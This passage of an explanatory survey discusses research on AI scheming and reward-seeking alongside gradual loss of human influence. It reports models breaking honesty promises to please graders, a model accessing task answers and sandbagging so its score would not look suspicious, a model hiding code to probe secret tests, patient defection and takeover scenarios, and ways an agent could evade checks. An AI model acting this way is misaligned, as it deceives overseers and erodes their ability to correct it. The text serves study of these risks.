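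*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) used a similar game in which three of ten players secretly worked against the rest. Traitors played by GPT-4o survived to the end 93 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for DeepSeek-V3. However, all the players in a game were the same model, so GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because their opponents were gullible. Only 10 percent of votes by loyal GPT-4o players correctly identified a traitor, compared with 56 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

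### Models that follow the grader

Games show what a model does when somebody tells it to compete. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what training itself encourages. They examined whether models aim to satisfy the people they work for or the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. These aims are hard to tell apart because a model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

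The researchers trained two copies of the model to believe that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. The first copy was trained on thousands of invented documents which implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership preferred honesty. The second learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might suspect that a statement in its instructions was a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

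Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This effect also tended to grow over the run when the choice concerned only coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, while the relative influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

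A model like this behaves well while it believes that good behaviour scores well, and it could betray people without any long-term plan to do so. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties its behaviour to its developers' intentions once no grader is present. They add that if it wants high scores only as a means to something else, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. To an observer, the change in its behaviour could look just like a sudden defection that it had planned for years.

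The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

An AI can come to pay more attention to its grader during training even if nobody means to reward this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a simple simulated learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to occur with good actions became more common, and one that tended to occur with bad actions became rarer.

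Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of attempt by its success rate, the odds that the model thinks about its grader in a given attempt grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. The share of attempts in which it does so rises from 20 percent to about 61 percent after ten rounds and 91 percent after twenty.

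Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking in particular. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training tasks are varied enough. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, whereas a task-specific trick helps on only one.

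Training can't directly make a trait more or less common if none of the model's actions display it. A sudden defection that never happens in training earns no reward there, so training could favour it only indirectly, by strengthening something the model does show, such as close attention to who is watching.

### Does training leave only the patient ones?

Some people expect training to produce misaligned AIs that wait instead of taking power gradually. Developers retrain or replace a model when they notice it misbehaving, so a misaligned AI that takes power in small amounts doesn't last. The ones that remain either don't act on their aims or wait for an opportunity so large that nobody could correct them afterwards. On this view, most misaligned AIs will have either almost no power or a great deal of it.

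As in the earlier example of reckless and patient models, removing the models that visibly misbehave means that most of the remaining misaligned models are patient, but it doesn't make patient models common overall. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate models are honest, 90 misbehave in small ways and 10 are patient models waiting to defect. If developers removed all 90, the patient models would make up about 1.1 percent of the rest, up from 1 percent.

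Retraining is more worrying than removal, because it could teach a model that misbehaves in small ways to wait until nobody is looking. If it made 80 of the 90 honest and taught the other 10 to wait, the number of waiting models would double. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that gives this concern some support. In that study, training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

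Training could also make small deviations subtler instead of eliminating them. If developers penalise every manipulative message they notice, a model may learn forms of manipulation that they miss. It would then keep exploiting trust gradually, unless it expected to gain more by waiting for a chance to take over.

So far, small deviations have persisted, and not only in the incidents that users have reported. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from developers and outside testers:

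- Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Its detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had recorded for a public model on the same test setup.
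- In about 5 percent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words.

These cases count against the claim that training has already removed small deviations. One reason some remain is that training rewards them. If a grader checks only whether the tests pass, a model that cheats undetected gets the same score as one that solved the problem, and a better score than one that honestly failed. Training can therefore strengthen deviations that raise the score, even as it removes those that lower it. The Mythos case is also a small example of gradual exploitation, since the model accepted a smaller gain to keep its results believable.

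The same cases provide little evidence about whether any model is waiting to defect, because a patient schemer would avoid cheating that might expose it. This argument will become more relevant if graders improve and models stop cheating.

### The lesson of the talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of research on ape language in the 1970s. Many researchers then believed that apes were learning human language. When the chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water bird" on seeing a swan, people took this as a new phrase. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's signing and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising. Summerfield and colleagues object that scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks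 hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms.

Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a well-known study of models that deliberately underperform. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This result doesn't rule out that the model was simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

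Of the studies here, the work on o3 addresses the criticism best. Its two sets of documents serve as controls for each other. The researchers also first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party. They label the striking transcripts they print as cherry-picked. It is still uncertain whether the result extends to models with safety training, or to other developers' models, given the failure to reproduce it on Olmo.

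*The Confidence Game* has the clearest theory because it predicts how often an agent should bluff in each situation, and its mathematics questions have a proper comparison outside the game. But the researchers told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its payoff. The model may have bluffed because it was following these instructions, so the experiment measures how well a model exploits trust when asked to, not whether it is inclined to.

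The alliance games have the same weakness and fewer controls, and Curvo played only ten games per model. The failed search for a treacherous turn had a clear hypothesis, but without numbers, readers can't judge how thoroughly the team searched. The examples of cheating by Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to anecdotes, although METR counted how often it happened.

An experiment on whether models wait for a large opportunity before defecting would need the kind of check that Højmark and colleagues used. Researchers could train some models to behave well until such an opportunity appeared and others to be honest throughout, then see whether a proposed test could distinguish them. IARPA's programme suggests that the first group would be easy to train. Without such a comparison, researchers could not tell whether a model passed the test because it was honest or because the test could not detect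 waiting.

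## Telling an AI's exploitation of trust from structural loss of human influence

People and institutions may hand decisions to AI systems simply because they benefit from doing so. From outside, this can look much like gradual exploitation by an AI with hidden aims, because in both cases AI systems make more of the decisions and people find it harder to take them back. But the remedies differ, and tests of individual AI models can't detect a loss of human influence that no model is trying to bring about.

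### Losing influence without an adversary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a detailed account of structural loss of human influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence.

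People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms an incentive to produce those things. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. But a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so less and less of that income would reach workers. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 70 percent of spending and AI systems direct the rest. If human spending grows 3 percent a year and AI spending grows 20 percent, after 20 years people will spend about 80 percent more than they did at the start, but their share of spending will have fallen to about 10 percent. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

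Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This limited how harmful a culture could become, because a culture that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on among themselves would weaken that limit. States also depend on their citizens, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens.

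Using one of these systems to repair another can make things worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the state for money even though it no longer depends on them.

Every AI in this account may do exactly what its owner asks, so ruling out hidden aims would not solve the problem. The problem could also begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams do better in the market but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

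### Does it depend on misaligned AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, argues that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. If wages disappear, income still goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax whatever AIs earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, so it's hard to see why they would let it happen. The critic guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

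Kulveit replied that nominal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Property rights and taxes would protect people only as long as the state enforced them, and an AI that worked for a ministry would probably serve the ministry, not whoever headed it. Another participant objected that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion, an execution and an overthrow, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

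Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks disempowerment could happen even if AIs do what their developers want and approve of. The critic thinks such AIs would leave much less to worry about, but that this protection might fail if customers prefer AIs that flatter them. Companies may then stop selling truthful AIs, and people would never get their warnings. The критic's argument is a reason to think it less likely that everyone loses influence, but the critic concedes that most people could lose it through a process nobody planned.

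The critic also expects people to respond to a gradual problem as it appears. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that holds them back, conflict, and organised resistance. This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance, though mainly to explain why it might fail. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

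Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, so a sudden crisis wouldn't prove that an AI had planned it. Expectations can also weaken resistance. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who didn't want AI to rule humanity but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

### Speed and intent are separate questions

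The speed of a loss of control doesn't establish whether it is deliberate. An AI can exploit trust gradually and on purpose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, which doesn't fit this case.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses, mainly by how a catastrophe unfolds. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Society might survive manipulation, cyberattacks or job losses alone, but each could make the others harder to withstand.

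The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds intent to this distinction. In this version, decisive risks come from agents who deliberately use centralised power, as in a nuclear war, while accumulative risks resemble a financial crisis, which no single bank creates. Before such a crisis, a bank that runs short of cash can borrow from another, so the shortage doesn't prompt stricter regulation. The system seems sound until it is too weak to absorb a shock. Small accidents may therefore give little warning of accumulative AI risk, and Vredenburgh recommends stress tests like those central banks now use.

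Vredenburgh also explains why caution might fail even if everyone accepted it in principle. If each of 1,000 decisions to delegate to AI adds a 0.01 percent chance of disaster, no single decision looks worth stopping, but together they add almost 10 percent. A rule against serious risks would allow each decision even though it would forbid the series as a whole. This applies to a hidden agent's requests for access as much as to unplanned delegation.

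### Christiano's two kinds of failure

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future that contains both processes. The first part describes a structural loss of human influence. Machine learning makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. People correct the measures for a while, but the systems eventually become too complex for them to do so. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. AI systems in this part manipulate and deceive people because doing so improves a score, not because they seek power.

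The second part adds AI systems that seek influence, which training could produce by accident. At first, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or cyberattack might then make a few systems fail, which would worsen the shock and make others fail. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't remove. The same result could come more quietly, for instance if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

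One commenter doubted that influential AI systems would allow a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose from it and could police each other. Another answered that some systems might expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from the existing rules, or might fear that people would otherwise take their influence back.

Christiano sees no clear line between a measure that has stopped working and a system that isn't even pursuing the measure. The cascade also closely resembles the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, so observers couldn't tell from how a crisis unfolded whether any AI had wanted it. Christiano later called the first part misleading about timing, because the structural phase might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force. That would leave little time to tell which process was under way.

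### A purchasing agent with a growing budget

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI purchasing agent place orders of up to $1,000 without approval. Two years later the limit is $250,000, the agent controls 80 percent of spending, and the purchasing department has shrunk from twelve people to three. A director still signs a monthly summary but could not explain the choices behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same condition for humanity, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. An audit then finds that the manufacturer is overpaying by about 3 percent, with most of the excess going to a few suppliers.

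A structural explanation is that managers raised the limit whenever approvals delayed an order, because competitors were buying faster. The managers also judged the agent on delivery times, so it chose fast, expensive suppliers. Alternatively, the agent may want computing power that the firm doesn't control. It could have earned its authority through good work and then begun to favour suppliers that give it accounts on their servers.

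Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending. This would be a useful warning here, but the figure would be the same in both cases. The firm would learn more from the pattern of the bad orders.

| What the firm examines | If the agent has a hidden aim | If the cause is structural |
|---|---|---|
| What the bad orders achieve | They serve one aim across unrelated kinds of purchase | They improve whatever the firm measures, such as delivery times |
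| Where they occur | Mostly where checking is weak | Wherever the measure conflicts with the firm's interests |
| What happens when checking increases | They stop or move elsewhere | They continue unless the firm changes the measure |
| What happens when an unrelated model does the same job | They disappear | They return |

### How the tests can mislead

An agent with no hidden aim could produce every result in the hidden-aim column. Suppose it misreads most suppliers' catalogues but reads one supplier's correctly, and so buys from that supplier too often. The firm requires three quotes and a price check only for orders above $20,000, so the error affects only smaller orders. The bad orders favour one supplier, occur where checking is weak, and stop if the firm requires three quotes for every order or replaces the agent with an unrelated model. A supplier that hid instructions to the agent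 in its catalogue could cause the same pattern.

The firm could tell a quirk from a hidden aim by changing one thing at a time. It might announce price checks on orders above $5,000 but still require quotes only above $20,000. An agent with the quirk would keep overpaying between $5,000 and $20,000, while an agent avoiding detection would stop overpaying in that range and perhaps make more bad orders below $5,000.

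Suppose the firm starts with a 2 percent probability that the agent has a hidden aim. It then finds that an unrelated model doesn't overpay, and judges this result six times as likely if the agent has a hidden aim as if it doesn't. That raises the probability to only 11 percent, because a quirk of the agent's model would also be absent from an unrelated one. If the bad orders then move below the new threshold, and the firm thinks this is 20 times as likely with a hidden aim as without one, the probability rises to 71 percent.

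Replacing the model can also give misleading results. Managers often watch a new system closely and give it less authority, so problems may shrink even if their cause was structural. The firm should therefore give both models the same orders, instructions and limits. If problems persist after the replacement, the old model may still have caused them through long contracts or supplier accounts it left behind. The new model may also have similar aims, especially if it comes from the same developer.

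More checking can also improve the work of an agent that is only saving effort or trying to please its graders, and human staff may take more care during an audit. None of these tests would catch an agent that placed no bad orders while it waited for more authority.

Short trials can miss even a change that involves no hidden plan. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that gets a reward when its user approves of its answers. The user's reliance is the share of decisions in which the user follows the advice. After each round,

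*new reliance = (1 − d) × old reliance + b × (1 − old reliance)*,

where *b* is how strongly the advice encourages reliance and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. Encouraging reliance is an investment that pays off only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best policy never encourages reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. Checking individual recommendations wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because an adviser can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway.

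This adviser falls between the two explanations. Its only goal is approval, but it cultivates influence. An unrelated model with the same reward would have the same incentive, so the firm would have to change the reward or, as Oberman suggests, reset the adviser's memory often enough that it never benefits from the influence it builds.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

If the firm blames its model for a structural problem, it will buy another model. Purchasing may improve for a few months while managers keep the new agent's limit low, which could convince them that the old one was dishonest. But they will still reward fast delivery and dislike waiting for approvals, so the limit and the overpayments will probably rise again.

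If the agent has a hidden aim but the firm instead blames its own incentives, it may change the delivery target and hire more buyers, which would leave the aim in place. The agent can follow the new rules while it looks for other ways to pursue that aim, and the firm may make matters worse by asking it to help design the new controls.

A firm that can't tell which explanation is right could start with measures that help in both cases, such as making the agent's authority expire unless someone renews it, checking prices independently and keeping enough human buyers to take over. These measures would limit what a misaligned agent could take and slow the structural loss of control. Replacing the model would address only a problem in the model. But the measures cost money, and competitors that skip them gain an advantage. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to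 be mostly stopgaps, and think their success will depend on international coordination.

### How each makes the other worse

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as a cost, delegate more to reduce that cost, and end up with people who can no longer challenge the results. This process doesn't require malice, but an AI with hidden aims would benefit from every step, because it would have more to exploit and there would be fewer people to notice.

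A hidden agent can speed up delegation by encouraging reliance on itself. In Oberman's formula, suppose reliance starts at zero, *d* is 2 percent a month, and ordinary useful advice has a *b* of 5 percent. After two years, the firm follows the agent in 59 percent of decisions. If the agent doubles *b* by making itself more convenient and its alternatives less so, the firm follows it in 79 percent. The agent could do this without a single bad order, and the firm would have good commercial reasons each time it extended the agent's authority.

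Delegation can also destroy the evidence that would expose a hidden aim. If the firm's competitors use the same model, market prices will partly reflect that model's choices, so the firm may see nothing unusual when it compares itself with the market. If nobody has kept a record of how human buyers would have chosen, the firm has nothing else to compare against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority.

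Even a correct diagnosis may come too late to act on. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared large-scale delegation to AI with handing all the work to 100 billion employees. People who later wanted to reverse the delegation would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them.
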